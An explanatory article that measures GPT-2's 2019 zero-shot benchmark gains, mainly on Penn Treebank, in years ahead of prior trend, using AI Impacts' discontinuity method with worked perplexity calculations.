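# Was GPT-2 a Jump Ahead of Trend in Language Modelling? Its Zero-Shot Scores Measured in Years of Prior Progress

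## What did GPT-2 score, and what do the scores mean?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of text with an agreed way of scoring. The record on a benchmark is the best published score at a given date. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper behind the announcement, that GPT-2 had beaten the records on seven of eight language modelling benchmarks without any training on them.

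The count of GPT-2's seven wins doesn't show how large they were. One way to measure a win is to estimate how long the field would have taken to reach the same score at its previous pace. Doing this for GPT-2 first requires knowing what the scores measure and what kind of text they come from.

### Next-word probability and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next word in a text, and these probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example of an unfinished sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully". "Blue", "green" and "clear" are likely next words, while "refrigerator" is unlikely. A language model can help a speech recogniser choose between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" by giving the first a much higher probability.

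The same numbers give a probability for a whole text. Multiply the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. If two models run over a text that neither has met before, the better one is the one that gave the text the higher probability. The trouble is that the product shrinks with every added word, so a long text always comes out less probable than a short one. Perplexity corrects for length. If the text has N words, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

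Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N) = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

Lower is better. A perfect model would give every word a probability of 1 and would score 1.

If a model reading "the dog barked loudly" gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "dog" 1/4, "barked" 1/8 and "loudly" 1/4, the product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, because there are four words, which is 4. The second form of the formula gives the same answer. The natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.693, −1.386, −2.079 and −1.386, their average with the sign reversed is 1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4. The model did about as well on this text as a program that picks at random among four equally likely words at every step. A program that picks at random, with equal probability, from a vocabulary of 60,000 words has a perplexity of 60,000.

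If the model instead gives "loudly" a probability of only 1/1,024 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16. One badly predicted word out of four has quadrupled the perplexity, which matters when interpreting scores on any test made up of words that are hard to predict.

Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The first used only how common each word is and had a perplexity of 962. The second also used the preceding word and had a perplexity of 170. The third used the preceding two words and had a perplexity of 109.

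### Log perplexity

The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average inside the exponential above, which was 1.386 in the first version of the example. Engineers call it the loss, and training is designed to reduce it. Log perplexity is useful alongside the raw score because a drop of a given size always cuts perplexity by the same percentage.

Suppose one model lowers the record perplexity from 140 to 130, and years later another lowers it from 40 to 30. Both gains are ten points, but the first is a cut of 7% (0.07 in log perplexity) and the second is a cut of 25% (0.29). The first model raised the probability of a typical word by about 8%, and the second raised it by a third. These seem like different amounts of progress, though they look identical on a chart of raw scores.

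The choice of scale also changes how impressive a single result sounds. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) combined several models and reduced perplexity from 67.6 to 43.8. They correctly described this as a reduction of 35% in perplexity, or 10% in cross-entropy, which is log perplexity measured in bits. Published records are nearly always in raw perplexity, so anyone who draws a trend line straight from the tables is using the raw scale, even if they didn't mean to choose it.

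### Zero-shot testing, fine-tuning and extra training data

A language modelling benchmark usually has a training set that a model learns from, a small validation set that its developers use to adjust settings, and a test set that produces the score and should be new to the model. Researchers competing on Penn Treebank, for example, ordinarily trained a model on the benchmark's own training set, so the model had already adapted to the subject matter and odd formatting before the test.

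OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot. Its public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), defines this as using task-specific data only for a final test, never for training. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on one benchmark's training set. Radford and colleagues didn't fine-tune GPT-2 for any of the scores in their main table, and they wrote that it was unclear how much fine-tuning would improve its performance.

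GPT-2 was tested zero-shot, meaning that it had not been trained on the training sets supplied with the benchmarks, which tended to lower its scores. But it had an enormous amount of extra training data, meaning any training text beyond the supplied set, which tended to raise them. Most of the previous record holders had been trained on the supplied set alone.

### GPT-2 and WebText

Radford and colleagues trained four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Strictly, only the largest is called GPT-2. All four are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next word by weighing all the earlier words in its window, which here holds 1,024 word pieces. Little about the design was new. OpenAI called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters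 and more than ten times the data, and it was trained only to predict the next word.

GPT-2 was trained on a new dataset called WebText. Raw scrapes of the web contain a lot of unintelligible text, and paying people to filter them would have cost too much, so the team collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net approval from other users. WebText holds slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, which is between six and seven billion words at roughly six bytes a word. It includes no links from after December 2017. The team removed every Wikipedia page because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, and training on it would have made the results harder to interpret. Some overlap between WebText and the test texts remained.

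Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only if the models use identical vocabularies, and GPT-2 has its own vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces. To compare it with other models, Radford and colleagues added up the log-probability of the entire test text and divided by the benchmark's own word count. If GPT-2 splits "soonish" into "soon" and "ish" and gives the pieces probabilities of 1/10 and 1/5, the word gets 1/50. This puts all the scores in the same unit, but the vocabularies still differ, since a typical Penn Treebank model divides its probability among 10,000 entries while GPT-2 divides it among every string that anyone could type. If anything, that difference should make GPT-2's scores slightly worse.

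### The four benchmarks

**Penn Treebank** is the oldest, and it wasn't built for language modelling. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, who worked on it, describe a project that ran from 1989 to 1996 and tagged about 7 million words with their parts of speech, from sources including IBM computer manuals, nursing notes and *Wall Street Journal* articles. Language modellers use a small, heavily processed part of it. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives the size of this part as 929,590 words for training and 82,431 for testing. Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers prepared the standard version in 2010. They put everything in lower case, removed the punctuation, replaced numbers with the letter N and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. An "unknown word" marker replaces the rest, nearly one word in twenty. One phrase in the processed text is "the federal government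 has had to pump in $ N billion". To do well here, a model needs to learn short-range grammar and the conventions of financial news from very little text, with most of the rare words removed.

Merity and colleagues built **WikiText-2** and **WikiText-103** because they considered Penn Treebank unrealistic as a sample of language. They wanted a freely available benchmark that kept documents whole, so that a model could use a name from two paragraphs earlier. They took the 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", and kept capitals, punctuation and numbers. WikiText-103 has all the training articles, about 103 million words, and WikiText-2 has 600 of them, about 2 million words. Both use the same 60 test articles, some 246,000 words, and the test text differs only in vocabulary. The vocabulary has 267,735 entries in WikiText-103, where an unknown-word marker replaces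 0.4% of the words, and 33,278 in WikiText-2, where it replaces 2.6%.

In **LAMBADA**, the task is to predict only the last word of a short passage. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, 5,153 of them for the final test. In one passage, the narrator escapes a stifling kitchen, sits down under a tree and breakfasts on buttered toast, fresh fruit and cold, clean water. The last sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". Anyone who has read the whole passage can guess the word, but it could be almost anything to someone who sees only the last sentence.

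The team made sure of this by filtering the candidate passages in three stages. First it ran four simple language models over them and threw out every passage in which any model gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then two people in turn had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Finally, the team showed other people only the last sentence, and kept the passage only if ten of them failed with three guesses each. About one candidate in 25 survived. The filtering made models' scores much worse. An LSTM, a type of neural network that was then among the best for language modelling, had a perplexity of 149 on unfiltered passages from the same novels and 5,357 on LAMBADA.

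Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models were bound to fail on LAMBADA, because they had picked its passages partly for being ones where such models fail. This selection affects how any later score should be read. A perplexity that starts in the thousands can also fall much further than one that starts at 140. Paperno and colleagues preferred to judge models by accuracy, the share of last words that a model gets exactly right, and reported perplexity mainly because every accuracy was near zero.

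### The scores

The table gives the scores Radford and colleagues reported for the largest GPT-2 model beside the records they listed. The last two columns are calculated from those two numbers. The three smaller models did worse on every row.

| Benchmark | Measure | Old record | GPT-2, zero-shot | Change | Change in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 | −23% | −0.26 |
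| WikiText-2 | perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 | −53% | −0.76 |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 | −4% | −0.05 |
| LAMBADA | perplexity | 99.8 | 8.63 | −91% | −2.45 |
| LAMBADA | accuracy | 59.23% | 63.24% | +4.0 points | – |
| One Billion Word | perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 | +93% | +0.66 |

GPT-2's perplexities in this table were measured after reversible rules called de-tokenizers undid some of the benchmarks' artificial formatting. The other three of the eight benchmarks were the Children's Book Test, where a model picks a missing word from ten options, and enwik8 and text8, which score prediction per byte or per character. GPT-2 set new records on all three.

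GPT-2 fell short of the record only on One Billion Word, where its perplexity was nearly twice as high. Chelba and colleagues built this benchmark from about 0.8 billion words of text and put the sentences in random order, so earlier sentences don't help a model predict the current one. Radford and colleagues attributed GPT-2's result to the shuffling and to the size of the training set, which gave the specialised models plenty to learn from. That explanation is plausible, but it also counts against reading GPT-2's wins on the other seven benchmarks as one general leap in predicting English.

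GPT-2's wins varied greatly in size. Its gain on LAMBADA was about 111 times its gain on WikiText-103 in raw perplexity points, and about 53 times in log perplexity. Even within LAMBADA, the size of the gain depends on the metric. Perplexity fell by a factor of more than eleven, while accuracy rose by four percentage points, and only with a filter that stopped GPT-2 from answering with very common words such as "the". Without the filter, its accuracy was 52.66%.

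Most of these gains also have no obvious upper limit to compare them with. OpenAI listed human performance as unknown for Penn Treebank and the two WikiText sets. It put human performance on LAMBADA at over 95% accuracy and a perplexity of about 1 to 2, and GPT-2 was still far from both.

The old records also differ in age. The LAMBADA perplexity of 99.8 comes from a 2016 paper, the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 figures from a 2018 paper, and the WikiText-103 figure from January 2019, a few weeks before GPT-2. Because scores had been falling fast, a large gain on a two-year-old record might only match the earlier pace, while a small gain on a month-old record might be well ahead of it. To compare the gains, we therefore need to work out how many years of earlier progress each was worth.

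## How is a better score converted into years of progress?

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, published online in June 2019 by the research group AI Impacts, describes a way to convert an improvement in any technology into years of progress. AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance in sudden jumps, so it searched for such jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. It calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning progress far above what extrapolating the past trend would predict.

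The researchers pick a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collect the records set over time. For each new record, they decide what the trend had been up to then and work out its average yearly rate. They extend the trend to the date of the new record and measure how far beyond it the record lies. They then divide that distance by the yearly rate to convert it into years.

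In the group's own example, the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. The trend therefore predicts 610 units today, but a new technology reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have actually passed, so the technology is 95 years ahead of trend. As a formula:

Years ahead of trend = (gain over the last record ÷ prior rate) − years since the last record

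Without the subtraction, any record set after a long gap would look like a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the result is zero, which is not a discontinuity. The result is negative when a model breaks a record but is still behind trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judges separately whether the jump is robust, meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new record can be decades ahead of a trend that was never reliable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of book production, where the data points are a century apart and the trend is so noisy that being a hundred years ahead of the best guess now and then isn't very surprising. The group found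 88 jumps of ten years or more in the 38 trends it studied, and judged only 20 of them robust. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts can't show how common jumps are in technology generally.

### Four choices that change the answer

The formula is simple, but someone has to choose the prior rate, and the choice can matter more than the new score does. Take an invented benchmark with these record perplexities, each dating from January of its year:

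| | 2010 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 (new model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 160 | 140 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

From 2010 to 2018 the record fell by 120 points, or 15 a year. At that rate, the new model's 30-point gain equals two years of progress. Only one year has passed, so the model is one year ahead of trend. On the logarithmic scale, every halving counts as the same amount of progress because each is the same percentage cut. The record halved twice in those eight years, and the new model halved it twice more in one year. On this scale its gain equals eight years of progress, which puts it seven years ahead of trend.

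For any record that has been falling, the logarithmic scale gives more years of progress than the raw scale, because each point counts for more when the record is already low. The logarithmic scale also suits perplexity better, since a record of 40 falling by 15 points a year would reach zero in under three years, which is impossible. Nuño Sempere found the same problem with the time needed to travel around the Earth in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend in raw travel time and 27.5 years ahead in its logarithm, but Sempere noted that the raw trend would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

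Taking the logarithm doesn't always make a trend straight, however. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of trend, assuming ships grew by equal amounts or equal percentages each year. But naval ships had been growing along a steeper curve, and Grace reports that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

The result also depends on how far back the researcher looks. AI Impacts takes the average rate between the first and last points of a window that the researcher chooses, rather than fitting a line through all the points. If the window for the invented benchmark contains only the last two records, the prior rate is 20 points a year, or one halving every two years, and the new model is half a year ahead on the raw scale and three years ahead on the logarithmic one. A long window evens out lucky results, but it may cover years when researchers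 were using quite different methods. The recent pace is easier to see in a short window, but the rate then depends entirely on two scores and their dates. If the record of 80 had first appeared in July 2017 instead of January 2016, the short-window rate would be 80 points a year and the new model would be more than half a year behind trend on the raw scale.

A researcher might also split the series into two trends, since the record barely moved before 2014 and then fell quickly. AI Impacts usually waits for two points in a row that show faster progress before it accepts a faster trend, and then judges the third point against that trend. The invented records of 2016 and 2018 both show faster progress, so the researcher would compare the new model with a line that starts in 2014 and falls by 25 points a year. The model would be only 0.2 years ahead of that trend, or 3.4 years ahead on the logarithmic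 scale.

Splitting a trend can also make jumps bigger. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of more than ten years when it treats all the records as one linear trend. When it divides them into several linear trends, it finds jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all by jet-powered vehicles. Progress had slowed to 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet-powered record holder, so the jets were more years ahead of the recent trend than of the trend over the whole history.

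This problem is common. Grace counted sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Even when a trend has clearly sped up, it can be hard to say when. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a recent trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. One set of estimates there has a median date for the break of spring 2024, but a 5th percentile of early 2023.

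The last choice is which results to include in the series. Suppose the invented record of 40 came from a model with extra training data, and someone leaves it out for that reason. The last record is then the 80 set in January 2016, three years before the new model. The prior rate drops to 13.3 points a year, or one halving every six years, while the gain grows to 70 points, or three halvings. This puts the new model 2.3 years ahead on the raw scale and 15 years ahead on the logarithmic one. Leaving out that one result more than doubles both leads and takes the logarithmic one over the ten-year threshold.

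| Choice of trend | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| All records, 2010 to 2018 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Last two records, 2016 and 2018 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| New line from 2014 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| All records except that of 2018 | 2.3 | 15.0 |

If the series is so narrow that the new model is its first member, there is no prior rate of progress to divide by. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. By the formula, that was infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and normally requires at least two earlier data points before measuring a jump.

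### AlexNet, a jump against two years of data

Language modelling benchmarks are young, so there are few past records from which to estimate a trend. The closest precedent is AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs labelled photographs. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label wasn't among a program's five guesses.

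The contest had begun only in 2010, when the best error was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports a best error of 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. Every other team in 2012 got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

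The prior rate was thus 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points equalled 3.9 years of progress at that rate but took one year, so it was about three years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this figure, as well as four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal (one divided by the error). AI Impacts thought the logarithm and reciprocal were more plausible scales, since cutting the error from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But the earlier curve had only two points, and the group called its shape "entirely ambiguous".

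The AlexNet team also entered a version trained on extra images, which had an error of 15.3%. The same calculation gives that version leads of about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. AlexNet's lead is under ten years in every case, and AI Impacts concluded that it was not a ten-year discontinuity.

That conclusion is correct, but no other was possible on the raw scale. Even a program with no errors would have gained only 25.8 points in 2012. At 2.4 points a year, that is 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 years ahead of trend. On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year jump would have required an error of about 9.7%.

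### Does a ten-year threshold suit a benchmark?

The winning ImageNet error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the organisers had retired the classification contest by 2017, so it ran for about seven years. To meet a ten-year threshold, a program would have to skip more years of progress than the whole contest covered.

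The threshold is also harder to reach when a field is moving faster. Suppose a new model arrives one year after the last record. To be ten years ahead of trend, it needs eleven years of progress. If the record perplexity had been falling by 2% a year, a cut of 20% would be enough. At 10% a year the model would need a cut of 69%, and at 20% a year, 91%. At that last rate, a 20% cut would be only one year of normal progress.

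AI Impacts was interested in discontinuities partly because an abrupt arrival of advanced AI could shift power suddenly and catch people by surprise. Calendar years are a sensible unit for that purpose, because a technology that arrives three years early leaves people three fewer years to prepare, however quickly its field usually moves.

GPT-2's scores shouldn't be reduced to a yes or no on whether they were ten years ahead of trend. A model 0.2 years ahead and a model seven years ahead would both get a "no", though only the first is roughly on schedule. A jump well under ten years can also stand out when earlier progress was steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018 in the rating of the best chess program, but it singles out a four-year jump in 2008 because progress had otherwise been so regular. Some of that jump probably came from faster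 computers, which the Swedish association that compiles the ratings introduced at about the same time as a strong new program. AI Impacts elsewhere dates what seems to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. A strict cut-off seems unwise when the estimate can change by a year even on one of the smoothest series available.

Each improvement can also be compared with earlier improvements instead of being converted into years. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) models record improvements this way, and its model implies that at most one in fifty improvements exceeds an order of magnitude. This method avoids the problems with dates but doesn't measure how early a result arrived. An estimate in years does, provided it is reported with the range of answers that reasonable choices produce.

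### The calculation for GPT-2

AI Impacts never published an estimate of years of progress for GPT-2. Chess and image recognition are the only AI topics among its finished case studies, and its wiki index lists no others. Its *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), which appeared a year after GPT-2, covers suggestions that the group had investigated only partly or not at all. These include sewing machines, Kevlar and MP3 files, but no trend in language modelling.

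The published scores are enough to do the calculation, and the same procedure works for all four benchmarks:

1. Date each record by the first public version of the paper that reported it, because formal publication can come months later.
2. Work out the prior rate over a long window, from the first record by a neural network to the last record before GPT-2, and over a short window, from the last two records before GPT-2.
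3. Do this in raw scores and, for perplexity, in logarithms as well.
4. Divide GPT-2's gain by each rate, then subtract the time between the last record and 14 February 2019.

Each perplexity benchmark therefore has four answers, and LAMBADA accuracy has two. AI Impacts picks the window that seems to fit best, whereas this procedure fixes both windows in advance so that nobody can choose one after seeing which makes GPT-2 look better. However, a fixed window will sometimes fit badly. The short window is less reliable because two records published a few weeks apart can imply a yearly rate that no field could sustain.

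## How far ahead of trend was the Penn Treebank score?

GPT-2 lowered the Penn Treebank record from 46.54 to 35.76. This was one to two years ahead of the trend since 2012, but seven to nine years ahead of the trend over the ten months before the old record appeared, because scores had almost stopped improving by then. The longer trend is the better guide, since the slow months followed an unusually fast year and the benchmark's small training set probably caused the slowdown.

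### The records from 2012 to 2018

The history below covers single models, because GPT-2 is one. Researchers separately list ensembles, which average the predictions of several models and usually score better.

The first neural networks to do well on Penn Treebank were recurrent networks, which read words one at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) quotes results from Tomas Mikolov's 2012 doctoral thesis, in which a model based on counts of five-word sequences had a perplexity of 141 and a recurrent network had 123.2. Also in 2012, Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig gave a recurrent network information about the topic of the text. They combined this network with a five-word-sequence model and a cache, which raises the probability of recent words, and reached a perplexity of 92.0.

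Most of the later progress came from better ways of training LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. A large network tends to memorise a training set this small. Dropout counters this by switching off random parts of the network during training. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) showed how to use dropout without damaging the LSTM's memory, and reached 78.4. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) kept the same parts switched off from one word to the next and reached 73.4.

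In 2016 two teams changed the network itself. Zilly and colleagues let it update its memory several times per word and reached 65.4, while Zoph and Le had a reinforcement learning program design its basic unit and reached 62.4. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) then beat both designs with a carefully tuned LSTM that scored 58.3.

The record fell quickly for the rest of 2017. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, disabled random connections inside the LSTM's memory during training and averaged the weights from the later stages of training. Their model scored 57.3, or 52.8 with a cache. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, replaced the cache with dynamic evaluation, which lets a model keep adjusting its weights on the test text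 it has already read. Their score was 51.1. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, computed 15 sets of next-word probabilities at each step instead of the usual one and took a weighted average. With dynamic evaluation, their model scored 47.69.

Three papers from August and September 2018 refined this design. *Improved Language Modeling by Decoding the Past* (Brahma, 2018) trained the model so that its prediction of the next word held enough information to recover the previous word. *Direct Output Connection for a High-Rank Language Model* (Takase, Suzuki and Nagata, 2018) computed some of the probability sets from a middle layer of the network. *FRAGE* (Gong, He et al., 2018) found that networks represent rare words quite differently from common words with similar meanings, and added a training signal that removes the difference. Its score of 46.54 was the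 record that GPT-2 beat.

| Date | Work | With a cache or dynamic evaluation | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mikolov's thesis | 123.2 (dynamic evaluation) | 124.7 |
| 2012 | Mikolov and Zweig | 92.0 (cache) | – |
| September 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues | – | 78.4 |
| December 2015 | Gal and Ghahramani | – | 73.4 |
| July 2016 | Zilly and colleagues | – | 65.4 |
| November 2016 | Zoph and Le | – | 62.4 |
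| July 2017 | Melis and colleagues | – | 58.3 |
| August 2017 | Merity and colleagues | 52.8 (cache) | 57.3 |
| September 2017 | Krause and colleagues | 51.1 (dynamic evaluation) | 57.7 |
| November 2017 | Yang and colleagues | 47.69 (dynamic evaluation) | 54.44 |
| August 2018 | Brahma | 47.3 (dynamic evaluation) | 53.8 |
| August 2018 | Takase and colleagues | – | 52.38 |
| September 2018 | Gong and colleagues | 46.54 (dynamic evaluation) | 53.31 |
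| February 2019 | GPT-2 | – | 35.76 |

The scores for Mikolov and Zweig, Zilly and colleagues, and Zoph and Le are the ones that Krause and colleagues list in their comparison.

### Years ahead of trend

GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 46.54 to 35.76, a drop of 10.78 points, or ln(46.54 ÷ 35.76) = 0.263 in log perplexity. This came five months (0.42 years) after the previous record.

The long window starts from Mikolov and Zweig's 92.0, the best neural score of 2012. If that result is dated to July 2012, the window lasts 6.17 years, counted in whole months. Dating it to any other month of 2012 would change the answers by at most 0.2 years.

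- Raw scale: the record fell by 45.46 points, or 7.37 a year. GPT-2's gain equals 10.78 ÷ 7.37 = 1.46 years of progress, and subtracting 0.42 leaves a lead of 1.0 years.
- Logarithmic scale: the record fell by 0.681, or 0.1105 a year. GPT-2's gain equals 0.263 ÷ 0.1105 = 2.38 years of progress, which leaves a lead of 2.0 years.

The short window should strictly run between the last two records before GPT-2, Brahma's 47.3 and Gong and colleagues' 46.54, but these appeared only a month apart. A fall of 0.76 points in one month gives a rate of 9.1 points a year, which is hardly reliable. Starting from Yang and colleagues' 47.69 instead gives a fall of 1.15 points in ten months, or 1.38 a year. The table shows both rates.

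| Trend before GPT-2 | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Long window: July 2012 to September 2018 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Short window: November 2017 to September 2018 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Last two records exactly: August to September 2018 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Counting Brahma's paper shortens GPT-2's lead by more than six years, even though the paper lowered the record by only 0.39 points.

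The ten-month version is also very sensitive to small differences in the scores. When Krause and colleagues retrained the model of Merity and colleagues from the published code, they got 57.7 instead of 57.3. If the November 2017 record had differed by the same 0.4 points, GPT-2's lead over the trend on the raw scale would have been 11.6 years with a lower record or 5.4 years with a higher one. Takase and colleagues changed the score of Yang's design, without dynamic evaluation, by about 0.7 points just by adjusting some training settings. The total improvement of 1.15 points isn't much larger than these differences, so it gives a poor estimate of how fast the field was improving.

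The long window is much more robust. Starting it from Mikolov's plain recurrent network at 123.2 reduces the leads to 0.5 and 1.3 years. Allowing ensembles would change the starting point to 72.9, a score that Zaremba and colleagues attribute to a combination of models by Mikolov and Zweig. The leads would then be 2.1 and 3.2 years. Every version of the long window gives leads far shorter than the short window's seven to nine years.

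GPT-2's own score also makes it look slightly better than it was. Radford and colleagues report that their de-tokenizers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, but they don't give a separate figure for Penn Treebank. If the improvement there was 5 points, GPT-2 would have scored about 40.8 on the text as supplied, and its long-window leads would have been 0.4 and 0.8 years.

### Why did the record stall in 2018?

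Between November 2016 and November 2017, the record fell from 62.4 to 47.69. That drop of 14.7 points was well above GPT-2's 10.78, but the percentage drops were about the same, at 24% and 23%. Over the following ten months, the record fell by 1.15 points.

The short window gives such a large answer because it treats the pace of those ten months as the field's normal speed. If the trend from 2012 to November 2017 had continued, the record in February 2019 would have been about 37.3 on a straight line in raw perplexity, or 40.9 on a straight line in its logarithm. GPT-2's 35.76 would have been 0.2 years ahead of the first line and 1.1 years ahead of the second. Most of GPT-2's apparent lead over the recent trend came from catching up with the earlier one.

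Progress on Penn Treebank probably stalled because a model could learn only so much from less than a million words. The benchmark still had room for improvement. Every text has a perplexity that no model can beat, because some words can't be predicted from what precedes them, but GPT-2's score showed that this limit was well below 46.54 for Penn Treebank, and GPT-3 later reached 20.50.

Earlier papers contain much evidence for this. Zaremba and colleagues found that without dropout, their best LSTM had only 200 units in each layer and a perplexity of 114.5, because larger networks memorised the training text. With dropout, they could use 1,500 units and reach 78.4. When Brahma removed all regularisation (techniques that prevent memorising) from the 2017 model of Merity and colleagues, its validation perplexity rose from 60.0 to 108.6. Brahma calls Penn Treebank "a restrictive dataset" on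 which good scores need considerable regularisation.

Making the models bigger was therefore not an easy way to improve the score. The large LSTM of 2014 had 66 million parameters, but the record models of 2017 and 2018 had only 22 to 24 million. Yang and colleagues found that going from 15 sets of probabilities to 20 made their model slightly worse, which they attributed to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training text that don't apply elsewhere. On the One Billion Word benchmark, which has nearly a thousand times as much training text, the same method cut perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10 without dropout.

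GPT-2 did not face this constraint because it had learned from roughly seven thousand times as much text as Penn Treebank supplies, so it could use 1,542 million parameters without memorising all of that text. Radford and colleagues noted that its improvements were large on small datasets such as Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

Ten months is too short a time to conclude that researchers had reached the best possible score for models trained only on the supplied text. Progress had slowed before: no single model in the table without a cache or dynamic evaluation improved on Zaremba's 78.4 for fifteen months. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two points in a row seems as sensible for a slowdown as for a faster trend. Brahma's record was a small improvement after a nine-month wait, but Gong and colleagues made a larger one a month later.

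### The trend without dynamic evaluation

Another reason for the stall is that the fast progress of 2017 included a one-time gain from the dynamic evaluation of Krause and colleagues. In this method, a model predicts the test text five words at a time and is scored on each prediction. After each five words, it takes a small training step on them, which makes similar text more probable. The method also gradually pulls the weights back towards their original values, so that recent text counts for more than much earlier text. The perplexity is legitimate because the model never trains on a word before predicting it.

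The technique was old but had become far more effective. In Mikolov's thesis it lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 124.7 to 123.2. Krause and colleagues lowered an ordinary LSTM's perplexity from 85.6 to 76.2 with the old version and to 71.7 with their own.

From July to November 2017 the overall record fell by 10.6 points, from 58.3 to 47.69. The record for models without caches or dynamic evaluation fell by only 3.9 points, to 54.44, so nearly two-thirds of the overall improvement came from letting models adapt to the test text. All the record models of 2018 also adapted this way, but they gained 6.5 to 6.8 points from it, about the same as Yang and colleagues had, so the technique still lowered scores but no longer added to progress.

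Radford and colleagues did not update GPT-2's weights during the test, so the calculation is worth repeating with models under the same restriction. The best earlier score without a cache or dynamic evaluation was 52.38, which Takase and colleagues reported six months before GPT-2. GPT-2 improved on it by 16.62 points, or 0.382 in log perplexity.

| Trend without a cache or dynamic evaluation | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
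|---|---|---|
| Long window: Mikolov's 124.7 in 2012 to 52.38 in August 2018 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Short window: 54.44 in November 2017 to 52.38 in August 2018 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

The long-window leads barely change because, although GPT-2's gain is larger, these scores also fell faster over the six years. The short-window leads shrink by nearly two years because progress among these models slowed less in 2018. Their record fell by 2.06 points in nine months, a yearly rate about twice that of the overall record. The last two records alone, Brahma's 53.8 and Takase's 52.38, give no usable rate because they came out in the same month.

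Part of the stall may reflect which models received dynamic evaluation. Dynamic evaluation cut the perplexity of Yang's model by 12%. The same cut would have taken Takase's model to about 45.9, better than the record GPT-2 beat. If that had been the record in August 2018, GPT-2's short-window lead on the raw scale would have been 3.7 years instead of 7.4.

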